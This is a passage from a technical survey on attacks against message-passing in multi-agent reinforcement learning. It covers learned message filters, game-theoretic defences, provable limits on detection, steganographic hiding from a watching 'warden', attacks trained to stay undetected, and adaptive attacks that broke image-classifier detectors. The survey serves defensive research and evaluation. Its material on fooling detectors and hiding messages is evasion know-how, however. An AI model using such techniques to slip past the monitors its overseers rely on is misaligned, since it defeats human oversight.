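The third method, NDQ, learns to keep messages few and short. Its agents played two small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In the first, three Banelings, units that explode on contact, have to blow up an enemy together before another unit can heal it. In the second, only an Overseer knows where the enemies are, and it has to tell two Roaches. The attack sharply reduced the win rate, and the filter brought it back to around 60% in the first battle and 55% in the second. When Xue and colleagues retrained the attacker against the frozen filter, the win rate again fell significantly.

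They also disabled each half of the filter in turn. The team hardly recovered when random messages replaced the reconstructor's output. The team also did poorly when the filter chose at random which agent's message to repair. Both halves therefore matter, but random messages are a weak baseline for the reconstructor. Dropping the suspicious message altogether would have been a better comparison, and it needs no training.

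The freeze-and-retrain test did not vary the detector and the reconstructor separately, so it cannot show whether the new attacker succeeded by evading the detector or by sending messages that the reconstructor repaired badly.

### Why a mixture can beat any single filter

The obvious response to a retrained attacker is to retrain the filter, but the contest may then go round in circles. In this invented example, the entries are the team's return for each pairing of two filters and two attacks:

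| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Filter 2 | 26 | 34 |

A defender facing attack 1 does best with filter 1. The attacker answers with attack 2, the defender switches to filter 2, and the attacker goes back to attack 1. Each step is a best response to the other side's latest move, yet neither side makes lasting progress. A defender who must commit to one filter should choose filter 2, because its worst result is 26, compared with 24 for filter 1.

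The defender can do better by drawing a filter at random. If it uses filter 1 with probability *p*, the expected returns against the two attacks are

$$36p+26(1-p)=26+10p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 24p+34(1-p)=34-10p$$

They are equal at *p* = 0.4, where both are 30. So a defender that uses filter 1 in 40% of episodes and filter 2 in the rest expects 30 whichever attack it faces, 4 points more than the better single filter guarantees. An attacker that uses each attack half the time limits either filter to 30, so no other mixture of these two filters has a better worst case. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

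The advantage depends on the attacker not knowing which filter the defender has drawn. If the attacker can find out, it uses attack 2 against filter 1 and attack 1 against filter 2, and the expected return drops to 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 26 = 25.2, below the 26 from always using filter 2. A corrupted agent might identify the filter during an episode by watching how its teammates react to its messages. Drawing a new filter at every step would make that harder, but the returns in the table are for one filter used for a whole episode, so the defender would have to measure them again.

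### Growing the populations

Real attackers and filters do not come as a short list. Xue and colleagues build the list as they go, using a method from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) called policy-space response oracles. Their version, R-MACRL, works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of filters and a small set of attacks. Play every filter against every attack and record the average returns in a payoff table.
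2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives a mixture of filters and a mixture of attacks.
3. Train a new attack against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attacks.
4. Add both to their sets and play the missing pairings.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither side finds anything new, or until the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning because a fixed mixture of opponents, like a single frozen opponent, is part of the environment. Training only against the opponent's newest policy is the special case in which the mixture puts all its weight on the latest entry. This can cycle, as in the example. R-MACRL keeps the old attacks in the table, so a new filter can't score well if it no longer stops them.

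Training this way takes extra computing time. It starts with one filter and one attack, and each round adds one of each, so after ten rounds there are 11 filters and 11 attacks, or 121 pairings to play. Running the trained filter takes little computing time, because each of its networks has only a few small layers and the team uses one filter at a time.

If both sides always found true best responses, the procedure could stop safely once neither had anything new to add. But reinforcement learning may miss an attack that exists, and the failed training run then looks just like convergence. Mitchell and colleagues had already found that attackers can get stuck early in training.

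*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), which concerns faster methods for solving such games, separates what a payoff table can reveal from what it cannot. Applied to the defender here, with *σ* for the final mixture of filters, *A* for the set of attacks in the table and *V* for the team's expected return, the hidden part is

$$\delta_\sigma=\min_{a\in A}V(\sigma,a)\;-\;\min_{a}V(\sigma,a)\;\ge\;0$$

The first minimum covers the attacks in the table, and the second covers all possible attacks. Suppose the invented example has a third attack that limits both filters to 27. The worst case in the table is 30, but the true worst case is at most 27, so the gap is at least 3. Measuring this gap requires a new best response to the finished mixture, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning gives a lower bound on it.

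### How much the mixture gained

Xue and colleagues compared R-MACRL with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. They measured expected utility, which here means the team's expected return.

| Method and task | R-MACRL | Single filter | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 2.5% |
| CommNet, penalty of 0.5 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 10.9% |
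| TarMAC, easy | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | 3.8% |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | 4.8% |
| NDQ, Banelings | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 9.2% |
| NDQ, Overseer and Roaches | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 8.4% |

R-MACRL did better in all six tasks, and the intervals never overlap, but the gains are small. At 10 points per catch, a gain of 1.01 points is about one more prey caught every ten episodes, and a gain of 3.47 is about one more every three. The retrained attacker had lowered the team's score by around 11 and 6 points in the same two tasks.

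The utilities are also too high to be worst-case results. Without any attack, the team scored about 38 and 30 in the two versions of predator-prey, but the single filter has utilities of 40.74 and 31.91. In the freeze-and-retrain test, a single filter scored about 27 in the first version. The utilities are most likely higher because expected utility averages over attacks already in the populations, many of which do little harm to the filters they meet. A filter trained on team reward might also improve on the original messages, which would explain returns above the level without an attack.

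The results with two corrupted agents support the same conclusion. A second attacker should lower utility, but in the CommNet task with a penalty, R-MACRL's utility rose from 35.38 with one attacker to 36.83 with two. For TarMAC it rose from −4.08 to −0.70 in the easy version and from −9.33 to −0.90 in the hard one. Differences that large suggest that the scale changed between the two sets of runs, so the numbers cannot show how the defence copes with more attackers. With two attackers, R-MACRL still usually scored higher than the single filter, though on CommNet it led by only 0.39 and 1.56 points and the intervals overlapped.

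Xue and colleagues report no experiment in which they froze the final mixture and trained a new attacker against it, although they had run this test on the single filter it replaced and shown that the test matters. It is plausible that the mixture is harder to exploit, since a new attack has to work against several filters at once. But the comparison shows only that R-MACRL does somewhat better against attacks of the kind it trained with.

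The small teams are another limit. The predator-prey team and the two main StarCraft teams have three agents each, so random guessing identifies the corrupted agent a third of the time. That agent also makes up a third of the team, which gives it unusual influence. In two other StarCraft battles with four agents each, two of them corrupted, R-MACRL raised utility from 15.50 to 15.86 in one and from 17.03 to 18.39 in the other.

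### Repairing messages without trusting them

Later designs avoid a reconstructor that depends on the corrupted message. ADMAC, by Yu and colleagues, reduces the influence of unreliable messages instead of repairing them. Each message raises or lowers the receiver's preference for each possible action. A separate network estimates the message's reliability from what the receiver itself has seen, and the receiver multiplies the message's contribution by that estimate. For example, an agent that has already searched a spot and found nothing can give little weight to a message that places the target there.

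The estimator learns from examples labelled for usefulness rather than honesty. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would have chosen with no attack. Yu and colleagues trained the estimator on random messages and one kind of gradient attack, which uses the network's derivatives to find a harmful change. They then tested it on four other attacks in three tasks with five agents each. ADMAC had the best overall performance of the four systems compared. A hypothetical estimator that made no mistakes did better, so part of the remaining damage came from misjudged messages. The researchers concede that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry information that nobody else has.

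The attacker could change a message by any amount, which made the test demanding, but the test included no attacker that learned over many episodes how to get past the estimator. The stronger attacks aimed to make the receiver less likely to take its best action. Standen and colleagues point out that the receiver may then choose another action that is just as good, and their gradient attacks instead push it towards the actions it rates worst. An attacker rewarded for lowering the team's return learns by itself to cause harmful actions rather than merely different ones.

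Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, keep the two-stage design but change where the replacement comes from. Their module, Herald, uses past traffic to predict what each teammate should be sending now. It measures how far the received message departs from that prediction, allows for the prediction's uncertainty, and checks the result against the other messages that arrived in the same step. If the resulting trust score is below 0.5, Herald replaces the message with a prediction based on the history and the messages it accepted, not on the rejected message.

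Agents can play well using predictions of this kind. Hu and colleagues tested Herald in five StarCraft scenarios with three to eight agents while the channel lost 90% of messages at random. On average, the teams kept 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication. In the corridor scenario, six agents won 57.9% of battles with perfect communication, 52.5% with Herald and 6.1% with no messages. These results weaken the objection that lost information cannot be recovered, at least in games where teammates behave predictably. A message such as the Overseer's first sighting of the enemy would be much harder to predict.

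Herald's detector has the same weakness as the one that Xue and colleagues froze. Hu and colleagues use labels marking which messages are authentic to train a separate detector for each of three preset manipulations: changing 10 to 30 of a message's 33 fields at random, replaying a message from 10 to 30 steps earlier, and changing up to 30 fields by a gradient method. The gradient attacker has access to the receiver's internal state, but it chooses changes for their effect on the receiver's action, not to evade the detector. The detectors are therefore tied to the threat model they were trained on, which is the same criticism Hu and colleagues make of earlier defences. However, a new threat would require retraining only the detector and not the whole team.

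### R-MACRL in larger teams

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested R-MACRL on teams of seven to ten agents. They used what they call a learned adaptive attack, in which a reinforcement learning attacker sends messages that minimize the victim's reward. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) uses the same kind of attacker.

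Ma and colleagues' own method, DMAC, uses no filter. In the teams they studied, a few channels carried most of the traffic. With a communication method called T2MAC, for example, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of it. They train an adversary to find and close the channels whose loss hurts the team most, with a penalty for each channel it closes. They then retrain the team's communication with those channels closed, so that the team learns to rely less on any one sender. The table gives win rates for teams using T2MAC.

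| Task and number of agents | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, R-MACRL | Attack, DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 | 81.2% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 60.4% |
| Cooperative navigation, 7 | 87.4% | 30.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% |
| Traffic Junction, 10 | 91.7% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
| Predator-prey, 8 | 88.6% | 37.9% | 38.2% | 66.3% |

R-MACRL recovered between 1% and 17% of the lost win rate, and DMAC recovered between 54% and 61%. When there was no attack, R-MACRL slightly lowered the win rate, from 87.4% to 84.9% in the navigation task. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in the StarCraft task to the filter altering correct messages. DMAC raised the win rate without an attack in all four tasks.

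R-MACRL performed poorly in this test, but the results may be weak evidence about adaptive attackers. The filter did nearly as badly against randomly generated messages, raising the StarCraft win rate only from 32.1% to 36.7%. Random messages should be among the easiest to detect, so Ma and colleagues may have trained a poor version of the filter, or a filter that picks out one message at a time may not work well for larger teams.

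It is also unclear whether the attack was adaptive, meaning trained against each defence. Ma and colleagues write that the StarCraft team with DMAC won 60.4% "against the same attack" that had reduced the unprotected team to 27.8%. If they trained the attacker once, on the unprotected team, and reused it, then the results in the table come from a static test, and an attacker trained on the new pattern of communication could reduce DMAC's lead. The computing power required may be one reason to reuse an attacker. Standen and colleagues note that attackers trained by reinforcement learning need a lot of it and work only against the system they trained on, so a full comparison of four teams in four tasks would need sixteen attackers for each communication method.

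## How much harm a sender can do while looking normal

A sender who knows what honest traffic looks like can choose malicious messages that honest agents might just as well have sent. Probability theory limits how many of these messages any detector can catch. More training can help a filter that has seen too few attacks, but it does not help against these messages.

### A limit on every detector

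Let *P* be the probability distribution of honest messages and *Q* the distribution of a corrupted sender's messages. Whatever its design, a detector flags some set *A* of possible messages. Its false alarm rate is *P*(*A*), and its detection rate, the share of malicious messages it flags, is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set:

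$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{B}\,|Q(B)-P(B)|$$

The detector's set *A* is one of the sets *B* that this maximum covers, so

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}=Q(A)-P(A)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics*, prove that a detector reaches the limit if it flags every message that is more probable under *Q* than under *P*. The designer would have to know the attack to build that detector.

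For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the total variation distance is about 0.04 when the means differ by 0.1, 0.38 when they differ by 1, and 0.87 when they differ by 3, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most about 5%, 39% and 88% of malicious messages, respectively.

Filters often catch far fewer harmful messages than the limit allows. In the one-number example, the filter with 1% false alarms caught only 9% of messages with a shift of 1, although the limit allows 39%. Bates and Tecchio show that when an attack shifts a normal distribution upwards, a plain threshold like this one catches the most at any given false alarm rate. So no other filter that judged messages one at a time, with 1% false alarms, could have held the retrained sender below a harm of about 1.3.

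### Plausible messages in the wrong situation

If a sender's messages follow the honest distribution exactly, the distance is zero, and a detector that sees only the messages does no better than flagging at random. The sender can still do harm, because the effect of a message depends on when it arrives. In Traffic Junction, a report that the crossing road is clear is ordinary, but it can cause a collision if a car is coming.

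Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, work through a small case. An agent starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker controls which state the agent sees. If it always shows the wrong one, the agent's average reward falls from 1 to 0, but the agent now sees state 1 twice as often as it should. To avoid this, the attacker can mix true and false reports in these proportions:

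| True state | Agent sees state 1 | Agent sees state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals match an honest channel's, yet the agent sees the wrong state in two thirds of episodes and earns an average of 1/6. To stay undetectable, the attacker gives up only a sixth of the damage it could otherwise do.

A detector that later learned the true state could compare it with each report and catch every false one with no false alarms, because an honest channel never shows the wrong state. The limit depends on what the detector observes, and extra context can increase the distance between honest and false reporting but never reduce it. The consistency filter of Mitchell and colleagues gets its context from neighbours' messages, so it can catch a plausible lie that looks normal on its own.

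A sender can do harm while matching the honest distribution when the same message is right in some situations and wrong in others, and nobody else can tell which situation holds. Receivers usually can't tell, because a receiver that could would have little need for the message. Teams can reduce the risk by having several agents observe the same thing, but the agents will then send partly redundant information.

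### What a long record adds

Small differences become easier to detect as messages accumulate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convenient here because it adds up over independent messages: if one message has divergence *D*, then *n* messages have *nD*. Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam’s method*, list this property together with Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For a detector that judges the whole record at once,

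$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false alarm rate}+\sqrt{nD/2}$$

Suppose each message has a divergence of 0.0002 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For normally distributed messages with standard deviation 1, that corresponds to a shift of 0.02 in the mean. The table shows the limit at a 1% false alarm rate and how well the best possible test detects that shift.

| Messages | Total divergence | Limit on detection | Best test for a shift of 0.02 |
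|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | none | 37% |
| 100,000 | 20 | none | over 99.9% |

At 10,000 messages the formula's upper limit on detection exceeds 100%, so it no longer protects the sender. The defender still may not catch the sender, as the last column shows. Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least half of *e*<sup>−*nD*</sup>. This limits detection to about 94% after 10,000 messages, which gives the sender little protection.

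The sender can respond by changing each message less. If messages are normally distributed, shifting one by *s* standard deviations adds a divergence of *s*²/2. To keep the total divergence at 0.02, the sender can shift each message by 0.02 over 100 messages but only 0.002 over 10,000. If harm is proportional to the shift, sending a hundred times as many messages still raises the total harm tenfold, from 2 to 20.

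Larger shifts can be detected within a few messages. In the one-number example, the retrained sender did best with a shift of 1.88, which a single message revealed only a third of the time. A filter that averaged five of its messages would catch it 97% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm for each group of five.

These calculations assume that honest messages are independent and that the defender knows which messages came from the same sender. Real messages usually depend on earlier ones, which can help the defender. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a power-system attack whose false observations passed a statistical comparison with the originals, but the changes from one observation to the next were clearly different. Mitchell and colleagues' filter checks one moment only, and they expect that adding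 earlier messages would leave even a fully informed sender far fewer options.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method eventually detects an attack with high probability, even one that starts late or changes along the way, provided that the defender has an information advantage. But a longer record doesn't help against a sender with zero divergence, because the total divergence stays at zero.

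### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography, the practice of hiding the very existence of a message, raises the same problem from the sender's side. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, starts from a story about two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will send them to a high-security prison at any sign of a hidden message. Let *P<sub>C</sub>* be the distribution of innocent letters and *P<sub>S</sub>* the distribution of letters with something hidden in them. The scheme is ε-secure if

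$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C\,\|\,P_S)\le\varepsilon$$

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Cachin uses logarithms to base 2. If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, a hidden message escapes notice with probability at least 2<sup>−ε</sup>, or 93% for ε = 0.1. For a series of independent letters, Cachin applies ε to the average divergence per letter, so the same label promises less as the series grows. After 100 letters at ε = 0.1, the guaranteed chance of escaping notice is only about one in a thousand.

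The receiving prisoner is an accomplice and the receiver in a team of agents is the victim, but the mathematics of the two cases is similar. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states that a hiding scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution in which each of two variables keeps its own prescribed distribution. The two-state table above is a coupling of true and reported states. A prisoner would choose the coupling that conveys the most information, while a saboteur would choose the one that reduces the team's reward the most.

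Cachin warns that the definition is only as good as its model of innocent traffic. Encrypted text that looks like random bits is perfectly secure if innocent letters are also random bits, but a warden would not let prisoners exchange random bits. A corrupted agent likewise has to match the messages honest agents actually send, and as a member of the team it is well placed to record them.

### Attacks trained to stay undetected

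Franzmeyer and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do while looking normal. They attacked an agent's observations, which could include messages from teammates. Their attacker minimizes the victim's reward while keeping the divergence between normal and attacked episodes below a limit ε. The limit covers whole sequences of observations and actions, so observations that each look normal but don't fit together would violate it.

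During training, a penalty grows when the attacker exceeds the limit and shrinks when it is below the limit. The exact divergence is hard to compute, so the penalty instead measures how far each false observation is from what the environment's dynamics predict, given the previous false observation and the victim's action. The attacker therefore learns to produce false observations that follow one another in a physically plausible way.

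The attacked agents performed four standard control tasks and were trained for a million steps, then frozen. In CartPole an agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that must move forward. The detector was trained on normal episodes and added up anomaly scores over time. Its threshold was set for a 3% false alarm rate per episode. The researchers adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which makes the test at least partly adaptive. The table compares their attack with a conventional one that ignores detection, under the same limit on how far each observation may change.

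| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, conventional attack | Detected | Reward, illusory attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attack kept about two thirds of the conventional attack's damage in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and nearly all of it in CartPole.

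In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each result, so normal behaviour would have set off about 31 alarms. The attacked episodes were too regular because the attacker had moved to the part of the normal distribution that the detector scored as least anomalous, instead of matching the whole distribution. A defender who also checked for too few alarms could have noticed this over many episodes.

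They also built attacks with zero divergence, which needed no training. The attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting state and then simulates an ordinary episode from there. In CartPole, the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The detector flagged these attacks about 3% of the time, as often as it flagged normal episodes. The reward fell from 500 to 30 in CartPole but only from 958 to 679 in Hopper. These attacks were not held to the tighter limit on observation changes used in the table. They were also not optimized for damage, so they do not show the most harm an undetectable attacker could do.

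Ten graduate-level students then watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 34% of normal clips as different, 32% of clips with the illusory attack and more than 80% of clips with conventional attacks. The study could easily have missed a modest difference between normal clips and those with the illusory attack, because it had so few participants and they marked a third of the normal clips as different. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

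This would be harder for a corrupted teammate. The attacker in these experiments controlled everything the victim saw and could simulate the environment, and the victim did not see its own reward while under attack. A teammate controls only one channel, and the receiver's own observations or another agent's messages may contradict what it sends. Some later versions of the attack are cruder. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns agents that act on images, describes one that penalizes the distance between each altered image and a predicted clean one. This keeps each image close to the expected one but does not guarantee that the images as a whole follow the same distribution as clean images.

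### Rare attacks and false alerts

Even a detector that works well can produce alerts that are nearly all false. Suppose a team sends a million messages, 100 of them malicious, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 malicious messages and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

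This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson (1999) described for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example has a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected security staff to stop responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A filter that blocks messages automatically saves staff time, but it blocks 9,999 honest messages along with 90 malicious ones.

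Grouping alerts by sender can help a lot when the malicious messages come from a few agents. Suppose the million messages come from 1,000 agents that send 1,000 each. If one agent sent all 100 malicious messages, those messages would set off about 99 alerts. An honest agent would average 10 and, if its false alarms are independent, rarely exceed 20, so the corrupted agent would be easy to find. If 100 agents each sent one malicious message, they would average about 11 alerts each, which is too close to the honest average to identify them.

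### Judging a filter by the harm that remains

Detection rates are a poor measure of a filter when the sender can choose how much risk to take. The measure that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, the damage from the strongest attack that can get past the filter, takes that choice into account. With *V*(*d*, *a*) again for the team's expected reward with filter *d* under attack *a*, and *V*<sub>0</sub> for the reward of an honest team with no filter, this residual harm is

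$$R(d)=V_0-\min_a V(d,a)$$

Using expected reward matters because the most damaging attack need not get through every time, as the one-number example showed.

This measure makes the detector in *Illusory Attacks* look less effective. Suppose the victim could stop safely at every alarm, so that a detected attack did no damage. The detector would then prevent at least 95% of the damage from the conventional attack in every task. But an attacker would switch to the illusory attack, and the reduction in damage would be only 30% to 36% in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper and about 4% in CartPole.

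Whether a filter helps on average depends on how often attacks happen, which residual harm does not measure. In Mitchell and colleagues' coverage task, the consistency filter lowered an honest team's coverage by 1.5 points and raised coverage by 12 points when each team faced the attacker trained against it. The filter therefore raises average coverage if more than about one episode in nine contains an attacker. The median lowered an honest team's coverage by 21 points and raised coverage under attack by 11.4, so it would need an attacker in about two episodes out of three to break even.

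## Image-recognition detectors that failed under adaptive testing

Only a few studies have trained a new attacker against a finished message filter, but image-recognition researchers have run this kind of test on dozens of defences since 2017. They found that even an adaptive test can be too weak to reveal much.

These defences are meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so slightly that people see little or no difference but a classifier mislabels them. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel affects the output. The attacker then makes the small change that most pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and repeats the process. Researchers measure the total change either as the Euclidean distance over all pixels or as the largest change to any one pixel. Two common test sets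 are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

Training classifiers to label adversarial images correctly proved hard, so several groups tried to detect and reject the images instead. These detectors screen images for a classifier in the same way that a message filter screens messages for the receiving agent.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

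In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers, assuming three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker did not know that a detector existed, the second had all its parameters, and the third knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the trained detector.

An ordinary attack on an image *x* looks for an altered image *x*′ that minimizes

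$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\ell(x')$$

The function *ℓ* is small when the classifier gives *x*′ the label the attacker wants, and *c* sets the weight of this term relative to keeping the change small. An attacker who knows the detector adds its score to this objective, so the search also favours images the detector accepts. When the detector was a neural network, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label alongside the ten real ones. Any image that received a wrong real label therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

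The table gives results for four detectors. The last two columns show the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker ignores the detector | Success of the adaptive attack | Distance, no detector | Distance, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
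| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | complete | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomized classifiers | MNIST | 75% | 98% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first detector caught nearly all attack images in the static test but none in the adaptive test, where the attacker had to change the image only 10% more. The third detector's static results depended heavily on the attack. It caught 99% of images made with two older methods but only 81% of those made with a stronger method, and at that setting it also rejected 28% of clean images.

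The fourth detector runs the classifier 30 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and rejects the image if the answers disagree too much. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, and would have seemed a fairly good defence if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack failed because the detector's score varied so widely in size that no value of *c* balanced it against the other terms in the objective. They then searched for images that a sample of randomized classifiers would all mislabel in the same way, and 98% of these evaded the detector.

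This detector made attacks harder. Attackers had to change MNIST images almost enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

The attacker without the parameters trained a substitute on different images, attacked it, and tried the altered images on the real system. Against the classifier with the extra label, 98% of the altered images succeeded at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 with no defence. Substitutes hardly worked against Tu and colleagues' vehicles, probably because separately trained networks encode their messages differently, while all image classifiers read the same pixels. Keeping the parameters secret may therefore protect learned messages better than it protects images or messages in plain English.

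### Differences that were not really there

Several detectors relied on a property that adversarial images supposedly could not avoid. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the data's variation they account for. Adversarial MNIST images had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images, where pixels in ordinary MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero. The attack had changed those pixels slightly, but an attacker could leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such blank border.

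Another detector estimated how close an image's internal representation was to those of training images with the same label. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. A designer who had tested only on MNIST would have mistaken a quirk of that dataset for a general property of attacks. Testing a message filter in only one game could lead to the same mistake.

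Carlini and Wagner also tried a statistical test that compares whole sets of images. It found no significant difference between clean and adversarial sets, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they concluded that statistical tests would need major changes to work. But the test missed a real difference on MNIST, where a trained network caught 98.5% of images from the same attack.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of detectors, including some whose parts seemed to complement each other, and found them hardly more resistant to an adaptive attacker than their individual parts.

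### When the attacker's search is broken

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with gradient attacks, and some new defences appeared to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. None had a proof of robustness, and all had been tested against attackers with full access to the model. Seven seemed strong because they obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless for the attacker's search but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

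One of the defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because a small change usually leaves the code the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixel. The defence's designers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the real code when classifying but replaced its steps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The approximate gradient pointed in a useful direction, and accuracy fell to 0%.

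Other defences transformed the image at random, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was misleading for the next. Attackers solved this by averaging over many draws. This reduced one defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had called an attack on its full range of random settings computationally impossible. In a third group, the calculation was so long that gradients became too small or too large to use, and the attackers again used an approximation.

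The sender in the one-number example could get stuck in the same way when it started from a shift of 10. Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search has failed like this. An attack with no limit on how much it can change sometimes fails, random guessing finds attacks that the search misses, or an attacker with the parameters does worse than one without them. Random guessing would have revealed the sender's problem immediately, and anyone testing a message filter could use the same check.

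Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks as they are generated, did not depend on obfuscated gradients. The best-known version still had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. But adversarial training depends on the quality of the attacks used in training. The designers of the ones-and-zeros code reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because the model had trained against a weak attack.

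### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The advice made adaptive tests more common. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any new defences came with such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all had been tested adaptively. They chose the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas, so the result does not show that every published defence would fail.

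The published tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some tests stopped the search for an attack too soon, or relied on gradients that the defence had made useless. Some used the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would not have found a successful attack.

The Odds are Odd proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores for the ten labels change. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images, and its tests included an attack that allowed for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that some images from standard attacks made the classifier far too confident, while others lay so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise changed the answer. They instead searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different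 label. The detector caught 17% of these, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

The detector now flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones, as had also happened with the attacked HalfCheetah episodes.

Another of the thirteen defences used so much randomness that it mislabelled even clean images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence mislabelled it. At 5% per attempt, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding within twenty attempts. A message filter that makes fresh random choices each time has the same weakness if a sender can repeat a message and the receiver acts on the first copy that passes.

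### What a good detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images and labelling them correctly are closely related problems. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

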